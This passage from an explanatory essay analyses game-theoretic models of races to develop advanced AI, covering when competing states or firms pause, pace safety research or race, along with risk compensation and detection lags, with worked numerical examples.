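But in the model, someone builds superintelligence even when both states pause, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If a state that paused gave up all chance of winning, it would face a 15% risk from a racing rival whether it paused or raced, and *C* would cancel again. Safe Harmony would then disappear between equals, although Trust could survive.

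Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. These show that people are worried, but not how a government would weigh a catastrophe against supremacy, which is what *C* measures.

### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing before rejecting it. Advocates of racing hold that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They fear what an authoritarian state would do with that power, and they believe a rival is already racing or soon will be. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

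If these beliefs are right, a country that stops alone gives up control of the future and may hardly reduce the danger. Delay would also harm people if AGI could cure diseases and slow aging. Going slower might not make AGI safer either, because researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to align them (make them act as their designers intend), and such systems could do much of the research themselves. And if AI begins to speed up its own development, a cautious country that discovers its rival has cheated may be unable to close even a lead of a few months.

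In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

### The reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of these premises at first but argue that racing is still a bad bet, because solving alignment would remove only one of several dangers. People could misuse an obedient AGI to seize power, a rival could start a war to stop AGI from being completed, and competitive pressure could lead societies to gradually hand over control to AI. The remedies for these dangers are largely political, and faster computers would not speed up legislation or treaties.

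Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

They then question the size of the prize, since domination may require a lead of many steps and a leader may struggle to keep one when rivals can steal its models or attack its data centers. In the payoff table, a smaller prize makes restraint easier. With *p* at 30% and *D* at 100, halving *W* from 25 to 12.5 lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival's restraint from 58% to 29%.

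Their own payoff tables begin with a prisoner's dilemma and end with a stag hunt. They make this change by lowering the payoff for racing, whether one country races or both do, and raising the payoff for mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They acknowledge that the numbers illustrate their judgments and are not evidence for them. Even in the final table, a country whose rival races does better by racing too.

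The reply is strongest where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race and that each influences the other's decision. In 2025 they saw little sign that governments were racing seriously, since public investment in frontier AI was modest and researchers still moved between countries. If a country starts to race because it expects its rival to, it may push the rival into racing. A country that holds back can still offer verified agreements or threaten penalties, though threats carry their own dangers.

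They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what, which is the case Tan analyzes. Advocates of racing can fairly answer that a government may have to act before it knows whether it faces such a rival.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a strategy for the United States that depends less on whether shared ruin deters a race. The country would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defenses against adversaries' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These measures could reduce the harm from losing to a rival, but they would do much less against a catastrophe that harms everyone.

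## When rivals can see each other stop

In Tan's model, countries race because each expects the other to deploy no matter what. Fear of disaster would again give them a reason to stop if each could see the other stop and would then stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how far two firms would go in that case. They find a level that no equilibrium exceeds, but the firms may run a very high risk of disaster on the way to it.

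### Two firms and a permanent stop

Both firms start with equal capability and advance at the same speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm is advancing. Its hazard rate never falls as the frontier rises. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational.

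If its rival stays put, a firm follows the single developer's stopping rule and takes another small step as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the added risk of disaster. The firm's patience doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss are both shares of the same future profits.

How much a step adds to a firm's profit depends on where its rival stands. The ceiling is the level at which a firm would stop if it were tied with its rival and believed the rival would never advance again. While both are racing, that belief is wrong, because the rival advances just as fast and wins back the market share the firm hoped to take. Each step is therefore less profitable than the firm expects.

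The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival never left the starting point. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist, although in their main example it starts with half the market and takes customers from its rival as it advances.

### Why no firm passes the ceiling

The proof works backward from the ceiling. Suppose one firm has stopped at or below the ceiling, and the other then reaches it. The calculation that defines the ceiling assumes a rival that stays put, so it applies here. The risk from one more step would at least offset the added profit, so the second firm stops too. This holds even if the rival stopped below the ceiling, because the model assumes that a step is worth no more when the rival is further behind.

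Suppose both firms are still advancing when they reach the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, for the reason just given, so either firm can end the race by stopping. A firm would lose by continuing even in the best case, where its rival stays where it is, so both stop.

This result rules out the worst equilibrium in Polborn's model, in which every developer goes to the maximum because it expects the others to. A firm that can show its rival it has stopped does not have to rely on those expectations. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can go past the ceiling when news is slow or when a firm doubts whether its rival is rational.

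A stop is harder to see in practice than in the model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data center training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds that a government without a clear view of its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that the industry has stopped.

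### Why one firm always reaches the floor

A firm that has stopped is either at the starting point or somewhere beyond it. Either way, a step is worth at least as much to its rival as it would be if the firm had never started, so the rival goes at least as far as the floor.

The frontier could therefore stay below the floor only if both firms stopped at the same moment. But a plan to do that would fail, because either firm could gain by letting the other stop and going on alone.

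The same temptation exists everywhere below the ceiling. If two firms are level and one stops for good, the other gains more from taking the next step than it loses from the added risk. So the two firms can stop together only at the ceiling, even if both would have been better off stopping together much earlier.

### Stopping apart

The firms can also stop at different levels, in which case the one that goes further still stops short of the ceiling. The firm that stops first accepts a smaller share of the market to reduce the risk. Its rival then has less market share left to win, so it stops earlier than it otherwise would. If the rival were going to continue to the ceiling anyway, stopping early would achieve nothing, and the first firm would do better to keep pace with its rival up to that point.

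An early stop works here as a commitment, which also helps in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a race to AGI. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that convincingly commits to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, the firm that stops second does at least as well as the one that stops first, so each would rather the other stopped first.

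### A race with numbers

Fudenberg and Koh's main example is a contest for market share. A firm at level *x* whose rival is at level *y* earns

*e*^(β*x*) × *e*^(γ*x*) / (*e*^(γ*x*) + *e*^(γ*y*)).

The first term is the value of the market to the firm, which grows at the rate β as its technology improves. The rest is the firm's share of that market. γ measures decisiveness. At a γ of 0, each firm has half the market, whoever is ahead. At a γ of 1, a firm that is one unit ahead has 73%, and at a γ of 2 it has 88%.

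One of their illustrations sets β at 0.3. The hazard rate at level *x* is 0.2 × *e*^(0.4*x*), so it starts at 0.2 and rises by about half with each unit. Adding up the hazard from the start to level *x* gives

*H* = 0.5 × (*e*^(0.4*x*) − 1),

and the chance of a disaster by then is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any industry. The risks below are arithmetic from their formulas.

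Without rivalry, γ is 0 and profit grows at 0.3 per unit. A firm stops when the hazard rate reaches the same figure:

0.2 × *e*^(0.4*x*) = 0.3, so *e*^(0.4*x*) = 1.5 and *x* = 1.01.

*H* is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of a disaster on the way is 22%.

With γ at 1, a step also wins customers. A firm's share grows at a rate of γ times the share its rival still holds, which is 0.5 when the two are level. Profit therefore seems to grow at 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 per unit, and the ceiling is where

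0.2 × *e*^(0.4*x*) = 0.8, so *e*^(0.4*x*) = 4 and *x* = 3.47.

*H* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the chance of a disaster is 78%.

For the floor, the rival is still at 0 and holds a share of 1 / (*e*^*x* + 1). The condition is

0.3 + 1 / (*e*^*x* + 1) = 0.2 × *e*^(0.4*x*),

which has to be solved by trial. At *x* = 1.91 both sides are about 0.43. *H* is 0.57, and the chance of a disaster is 44%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of decisiveness.

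| γ | Floor | Risk at the floor | Ceiling | Risk at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 22% | 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 45% | 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 44% | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 36% | 4.68 | 94% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 31% | 5.49 | 98% |

The ceiling keeps rising as the contest becomes more decisive, because a small lead over a level rival becomes more valuable. The floor rises at first and then falls. In a very decisive contest, a firm soon has nearly the whole market if its rival never started, so further steps win it few new customers.

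When γ is 1, the payoff from stopping first keeps rising up to the ceiling, so both firms wait and stop together at 3.47. If one firm stopped at 2, its rival would stop at 2.79, and the risk would fall from 78% to 64%. But the firm that stopped first would have less than a third of the market, so its expected payoff would be 26% lower than at the ceiling.

In Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, the firms stop at different points once γ exceeds about 1.8. With γ at 2, in the equilibrium where one particular firm always stops first, that firm stops at about 3.9 and the other at about 4.2. The risk is then about 88%, compared with 94% at the ceiling, and the firm in front holds 62% of the market.

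Racing doesn't make the firms richer. When both stop at the same level, each has half the market whatever γ is, so they would choose 1.01 if they could agree on a common stopping point. With the discount rate of 0.1 that Fudenberg and Koh use, that agreement would be worth 5% more to each firm than never starting, while racing to 3.47 is worth 27% less.

### Markets where rivalry matters less

The gap between floor and ceiling can be much narrower. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers production costs, and two firms choose how much to produce in a market where the price falls as total output rises. With a constant hazard rate of 0.5, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59. The firms cut their costs by 40% at the floor, with a 23% risk of catastrophe, and by 44% at the ceiling, with a 25% risk.

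A larger market makes these firms more careful. They already earn wide margins there, so cutting costs further raises their profits by a smaller percentage. If the highest price customers would pay were nine times the initial cost of production instead of five, the firms would not start.

Even with five times, the two firms would do best to agree not to start. When both cut their costs, competition passes much of the saving on to customers, and profits grow too slowly to justify any risk. The floor is a poor guide to what the firms would choose together, because it describes a firm that can still gain at its rival's expense.

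A third kind of market shows this more clearly. Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 0.8 and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by 0.5, however far either has advanced. If the hazard rises as it did in the market-share contest, the floor and the ceiling are both 3.47, and the damage each firm does to the other has no effect on where either stops. The firms would still prefer to stop together at 1.01, because their profits grow by only 0.3 per unit when both advance.

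### What the firms know about the danger

Neither firm in the model knows where the catastrophe threshold lies, but both know the hazard rate at every level. They go further when the hazard is lower, and in the market-share contest they go so much further that the total risk rises. With γ at 1, halving the hazard rate at every level moves the ceiling from 3.47 to 5.20 and raises the chance of a disaster by the time they reach it from 78% to 83%. If the hazard grew at 0.8 per unit instead of 0.4, the firms would stop earlier and the risk would fall to 53%.

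Mistakes about the hazard are worse. If both firms believed the hazard was half its true level, they would go to 5.20, where the real risk is 97%. One mistaken firm is enough to invalidate the proof of the ceiling, because a firm that stops at 3.47 can no longer count on its rival to stop too. The rival would go on to 4.40, where the risk is 91%.

A useful ceiling also requires a rising hazard. In the market-share contest with γ at 1, the firms would not start if the hazard were constant at 0.8 or more, and there would be no ceiling if it were constant at a lower level.

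The firms in the model learn nothing by waiting, because the danger depends on how far they go, not when. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) instead models two competitors that gain knowledge over time and can each build the technology now or wait until they understand it better. Firms may also wait to learn from a rival's release, as in the model by Choi and colleagues. Both reasons to wait could lead firms to stop earlier than Fudenberg and Koh's hazard rates imply, though perhaps only for a while.

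The ceiling can also disappear if stopping does not end the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider a state risk that remains at the level of the highest frontier reached, even after both firms have stopped. A firm then pays for a further step only through the increase in the hazard, and it stops when the percentage growth of its profit is no greater than

(growth of the hazard per unit) / (discount rate + hazard).

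In the market-share contest, the right-hand side can never exceed 0.4, while profit seems to grow at 0.8 when the firms are level. So level rivals don't have enough reason to stop, however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that expects to be ruined soon anyway has little future profit to protect.

### Unequal firms, and more of them

If one firm is more eager than the other, it may keep going after its rival stops. Suppose the value of the market grows at 0.6 per unit for one firm and 0.3 for the other, with γ still at 1. The backward argument now works only from the eager firm's ceiling, which is 4.26. If the other firm stopped at its own ceiling of 3.47, the eager firm would continue to 3.97 and raise the risk to 86%. The most eager competitor therefore matters most, as it does in Polborn's model.

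A leader that stops may give up its head start and gain no safety in return, because rivals add no risk by catching up to the frontier. Roussel and colleagues' "Subversion" world, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races, has no equivalent when firms start level. The New Indian Express argues that Dario Amodei assumes a "Subversion" kind of world in his September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, because he relies on export controls to hold back a rival that will not stop.

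The proof also holds for more than two firms. When one of five firms stops at the ceiling, the other four see it, and the same reasoning applies to them until one is left. But the ceiling rises with the number of firms, because each has more of the market left to win. If the market-share formula covers *n* firms, the profit of a firm that is level with all the others grows at β + γ(1 − 1/*n*). With γ at 1, three firms have a ceiling of 3.94 and a risk of 85%, and ten have a ceiling of 4.48 and a risk of 92%.

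In Polborn's first model, where each developer suffers the same loss in a catastrophe however many rivals it has, more rivals meant slightly less risk. In this model, a firm with a tenth of the market has only that tenth to lose.

More firms could also add to the danger directly, if each firm still advancing raised the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that even then, the frontier cannot pass the ceiling that one firm's hazard alone would set. But they suspect that in this case one firm stopping early might encourage the others to race for longer, because continuing would be safer for them.

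### Losses beyond profit

A disaster costs these firms only their future profits, but an extinction would also kill the people who run them. If a disaster cost each firm an additional amount equal to the value of all its future profits, the firm would stop at half the hazard rate. In the market-share contest with γ at 1, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.73 and the risk from 78% to 39%. If the additional loss were three times the value of those profits, neither firm would start.

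The size of the loss matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a firm at the ceiling can end the danger by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a sequel with a different model, that firms would find restraint easier if they took any of society's losses into account.

### If a stop need not be permanent

These results depend most on the assumption that firms stop for good. Suppose the two firms in the market-share contest, with γ at 1, agree to stop together at 1.01, the best level for both. If the first firm keeps the agreement, the second does best to continue to 2.34, where it has 79% of the market. It runs a 41% risk of disaster on the way, but its expected payoff is 37% higher than if it had stopped. The first firm sees the breach immediately but can't respond because it cannot start again.

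If the race could start again, the agreement would be protected because each firm could see the other break it. If a breach restarted the race at once and both firms continued to 3.47, the firm that broke the agreement would gain no lead, and its expected payoff would be 34% lower than if it had stopped at 1.01. Fudenberg and Koh expect that such threats could keep firms well below the ceiling. But they point out that the ceiling would no longer hold, because a firm that stopped there could not be sure the race was over. Threats to resume could then support races that continue past it.

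AI developers' own pauses have been temporary. In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for only a few weeks, to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model Astra (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). A rival that saw this pause had little reason to stop for good, since OpenAI could resume whenever it chose.

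## When safety research moves the threshold

A temporary pause can be useful if safety research catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the second model by Fudenberg and Koh, examines whether two profit-seeking firms would hold development to the pace of safety without a government forcing them to. Several heads of AI companies endorsed this voluntary approach in September 2026. But if safety can improve, firms may respond by going further than they otherwise would, which could leave the total risk unchanged or higher.

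### A safety level that rises

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. The safety level, the capability that current safeguards and knowledge can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Firms are pacing when they advance at speed *g*.

The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the safety level. Above that level, it is positive and never falls as the distance grows. If the frontier is above the safety level when a pause begins, the danger lasts until the safety level catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

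A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns

*e*^(α*A* − β*B*).

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, *g* at 0.5 and the discount rate at 3. They don't specify how long a unit of time is, but ten years is a convenient choice. The profits of two level firms then grow at 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

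### What a leader does while its rival catches up

Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands.

Tied firms race while they are below the safety level and keep pace with it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, which adds no danger because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm.

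A leader at the safety level paces while its rival catches up, and from then on both pace. A leader somewhat above the safety level pauses, although it may first race a little further to prolong its lead. A leader too far above it never pauses, because it would give up growth and remain at risk of disaster throughout the long wait.

Firms can be unwilling to wait for safety research even when they are only a short way past the safety level. Suppose the hazard is a constant 7.5% a year everywhere above that level. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that two firms level with each other will wait only if safety research would catch up in less than about ten months. If the hazard is 12% a year, they will wait up to 22 months. Firms further ahead than that keep racing, even though they would have kept pace with safety research if they had started at the safety level.

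### Three ranges of risk

Because the hazard may grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the safety level worth as much to the firms as the real race.

If both firms slow down from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because it loses the benefit of its own progress while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. These two amounts are the cutoffs between the model's three regimes.

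| Effective hazard | With *g* = 0.5 | With *g* = 0.9 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the risk is low, pacing fails because either firm can do better by racing forever. The firm that races sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a mutual race and earns at least as much. The worst its rival can do in response is to race too, and a mutual race is worth more to both firms than pacing, so no threat can deter either firm from racing.

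A hazard is "low" here if it is small compared with the growth lost by pacing. With *g* at 0.5, a hazard of 4% a year counts as low, although it adds up to a 33% chance of disaster within ten years and near certainty in the long run. Both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. People who would suffer from the disaster but not share in the profits have no say.

If firms can base their choices on the full history, low risk still rules out permanent pacing, but other arrangements might be possible. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only possible outcome if risk is low and the firms are impatient enough. With α at 2 and β at 1, this requires the discount rate and the effective hazard to add up to more than 5, which they do not in the example.

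At moderate risk, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9, one firm is at the safety level, and the other is 0.1 units behind. The leader can race immediately, which is worth 3.45 times its current yearly profit, or pace for two years while its rival catches up.

Pacing is worth only 3.40 times that profit if the rival then keeps racing, because the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. If the rival paces after catching up, the formula gives 3.70 times. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to slow down later. This resembles the stag hunt, in which restraint is worthwhile only when it is mutual.

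When the risk is high, racing forever is no longer the best response to a rival that races forever. A leader at the safety level would gain by pacing for a while, because the safe interval is worth more to it than the part of its lead it would lose.

### The threat of future racing

Firms can also sustain pacing if both follow the rule that they pace until either departs from the path, and then both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing, now and at every later point on the path. Their result covers hazards up to the upper cutoff. In that range, the threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

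Above that cutoff, a firm would keep pacing even without the threat, because racing away from a rival that kept pacing regardless would raise its profit growth rate by (1 − *g*)α, which is less than the hazard it would take on.

In the model, no firm ever has to carry out the threat, because each sees exactly what the other is doing. Real firms might accuse each other wrongly, and under this rule a single mistake would start a permanent race. The threat also deters less if a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a lead.

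There is some laboratory evidence that people respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices. Such reciprocity can help competitors stay restrained, but it can also lead one to copy the other's recklessness.

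The firms can also cooperate by taking turns, with one racing above the safety level while the other waits. If the hazard is constant and moderate and the firms are patient enough, both can earn more this way than by pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's turn because its own is coming. Taking turns is more dangerous than pacing, which carries no risk in this model.

Fudenberg and Koh find a limit to how dangerous an equilibrium can be when the discount rate exceeds α and *g* is above one half. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival also wants to survive. It would therefore reject any course of play so risky that it expected less than that minimum.

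### Faster safety progress

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, since the frontier pulls away from the safety level more slowly. It also reduces what firms give up by pacing, since pacing firms advance faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first under their assumptions about risk, so faster safety progress favors pacing. A higher hazard and greater patience among firms also favor pacing.

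With a constant hazard, the effect can be large. At a hazard of 0.3, or 3% a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing if *g* is 0.5. If *g* is 0.9, they are above the upper cutoff, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

The result is weaker when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the safety level. The slope is how much the hazard rises per unit of distance. The next table gives the cutoffs for this case, calculated from the model's formulas with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3.

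| Safety speed *g* | Pacing is an equilibrium if the slope is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if the slope is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With a slope of 3.5, both equilibria exist at all of these speeds. Even if safety advances almost as fast as racing firms can, each firm still races if it expects the other to. But faster safety progress would make a race less deadly. If two firms start at the safety level and race for ten years, the chance of disaster is 58% when *g* is 0.5 and 16% when it is 0.9.

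These results assume that safety progresses at a fixed speed, at no cost to the firms and regardless of what they do. But in the race to AGI modeled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms must fund safety and speed from the same budget. The results here also assume that both firms know the exact safety level. If they disagreed about it, one firm could believe it was pacing while the other saw the same firm as racing, and the rule that punishes any departure would be hard to apply.

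### Two ways to make a technology safer

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, reducing the danger above the safety level can make pacing harder, although a faster-rising safety level never does. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and the hazard above the safety level is 7.5% a year, so the firms can pace and face no risk. If researchers then reduced the hazard to 4% a year, permanent pacing would no longer be possible, and a race would bring a 33% chance of disaster in the first ten years.

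The same contrast appears when a developer has no rival. The lone developer in the earlier example stood to lose an additional 0.5 in a disaster and stopped at 0.25. The next table shows how two kinds of progress would change its choice.

| Where the threshold may lie | Developer's stopping point | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.2 to 1.2 (the whole range moves up) | 0.35 | 15% |
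| 0 to 2 (the range stretches) | 0.75 | 37.5% |

When the whole range moves up, the developer knows it can safely go further than before. It then has more to lose by going beyond that safe zone, where each step is as dangerous as before. When the range stretches, each step is only half as dangerous, but the developer takes so many more steps that the total risk rises.

The developer is better off in both cases, since it could have kept its old stopping point. Anyone who shares the danger but not the benefits would be worse off if the range stretched. Rivalry can eliminate even the developers' gain. In Polborn's linear example, developers went twice as far when the danger was halved, so they were no safer and no closer to winning.

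### Seat belts and racing drivers

Taking more risk in response to better protection is called risk compensation. The best-known study of it is Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper on American car safety rules. In the 1960s the federal government began requiring seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman found that deaths had not fallen.

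Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes Peltzman's proposal that drivers have a "demand for risk" and that the lives safety rules saved inside cars were offset by more deaths among people outside them. AI developers likewise share the danger they create with people who have no part in the decision.

Later researchers disputed how large the effect was. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to be much larger than the offsetting. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a sizeable but imprecisely estimated effect, and predicted that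 the highway policies of the time would reduce deaths only modestly. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most tests have found some offsetting, but they used aggregate data, which reveal little about how individual drivers behave.

The road evidence as a whole suggests that drivers lose part of the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but seldom all of it. Formula One drivers, unlike most drivers, are trying to beat each other, and *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that they became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. This evidence comes from one sport over one decade, but Formula One resembles a technology race more than ordinary traffic does, because a driver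 who uses a safer car to go faster gains at the others' expense.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how risk compensation could more than cancel a safety improvement in a race between states. Two states compete to be the first to successfully use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

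Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. If one state wins without a disaster, the other loses *e*, which measures enmity and is always less than 1. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. A state therefore has reason to wait, unless its rival is likely to win first.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25% chance per period of gaining a level. The leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the leader deploys a weaker version than it could, it runs a 5% risk of disaster. The table shows how the overall risk changes with the risk of deploying the most powerful version available. The overall risks are calculated from the model's formulas, for the safest equilibrium in each case.

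| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do before either reaches level 3 | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | Leader deploys the weaker version and laggard waits; if level, both deploy the most powerful | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 17% |
| 10% | Same | 11% |
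| 6% | Same | 6.4% |

If research cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16%, the overall risk rises more than fourfold, because the two states are no longer afraid to use that version. At 25%, both are afraid to use it and each expects the other to be afraid too. Improvements beyond 16% reduce the overall risk, because the states are already doing the most dangerous thing they can. But even when the version's risk has fallen to 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was before the research began.

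Behavior changes at risks of about 17% and 20%. An improvement that crosses neither point is harmless, and below 17% it always helps. Stafford and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds for two evenly matched states, provided the weaker version of the technology is safe enough and neither very effective nor very ineffective. They report that it also holds with more than two competitors, and in a version of the model where no level of knowledge makes the technology completely safe.

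Their figures are for the best case, in which the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. The figures also depend on both states knowing how dangerous each version is. If a state overestimated the benefit of a new safeguard, it could start deploying the most powerful version while the true risk was still above 20%.

### Enmity and laggards

Safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high. Bitter rivals will deploy the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer reduces the risk. Friendlier rivals hold back from deploying it, but a modest safety improvement may persuade them to deploy it while it is still dangerous. Less enmity is still better, because it never raises the lowest overall risk the states can reach and often reduces it.

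Much also depends on whether the state that is behind can catch up safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can race to catch up without endangering anyone, because one safety level applies to both firms. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard understands the technology less well and can cause a disaster with a version of it that the leader would know how to handle.

A laggard gambles in this way if it badly wants to avoid losing and its existing technology gives it a fair chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk and may become more careful. A close race is then safer than an unequal one. If enmity is only moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it waits, and the danger grows when it catches up.

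*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support for the worry about laggards, since participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are more dangerous because a leader with a large lead has room to be careful. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader may instead deploy early to end the race before a desperate laggard causes a disaster.

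### Whether to share safety research

If small safety improvements can tempt rivals to deploy, researchers must consider when to publish. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back safety results until they reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states have a good alternative to the dangerous one. Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which major powers have hesitated to field without a human in control for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on reliability could end that hesitation while serious risks remain.

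If rivals are already deploying their most powerful systems, every month of delay in sharing safety work leaves people exposed to a danger that researchers know how to reduce. The right choice therefore depends on whether fear of an accident is restraining the competitors. If AI companies are racing anyway, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when risk is low, safety work can do little to make them less cautious, and the case for sharing it promptly is strong. If a company is holding back a system because it judges the system too dangerous, a partial fix could do more harm than good.

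*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring a related model, concludes that technical research alone may not be enough and that people must also think strategically about how to deploy and govern AI. For example, an agreement not to use a powerful system until its risk falls below a stated figure would let researchers publish partial improvements without prompting anyone to deploy too soon. It would work only if the parties could check each other's compliance.

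## Hidden progress and distrust

A company can respond to a rival's change of course only after learning of it. AI companies do much of their work in private, so there is a delay, called the detection lag, before their rivals learn of a change. Even if a company can observe its rival well, it may doubt that the rival would ever stop.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent, then adds a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The delay is random and averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. The news is always true but does not include when the rival stopped. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped.

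When one firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing until it learns of the stop. In the meantime, the rival takes some of the first firm's profits, and the danger continues because the frontier is still moving. If the delay is long enough, a firm does better to keep racing against a rival that will race until it learns the firm has stopped. Neither firm then ever stops, so disaster is certain.

To isolate the effect of the lag, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. The hazard rate is a constant λ, larger than α, and the discount rate is *r*. Racing forever is an equilibrium when the detection rate is below

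*rα* / (λ − α + β).

With *r* at 0.1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and λ at 1, this is 0.05 / 0.75 = 1/15, so an endless race can sustain itself if news takes an average of more than 15 units of time to arrive.

If one unit of time is a year, stopping together is worth ten years of a firm's current profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 years, and stopping while the rival races on forever is worth 0.74 years. The firm therefore risks little by stopping first, and gains much if its rival learns in time that it has stopped. With an average lag of 15 years and a hazard rate of 1 a year, the chance that the rival learns this before the disaster is only one in 16, but that is enough to make the firm indifferent between stopping and racing.

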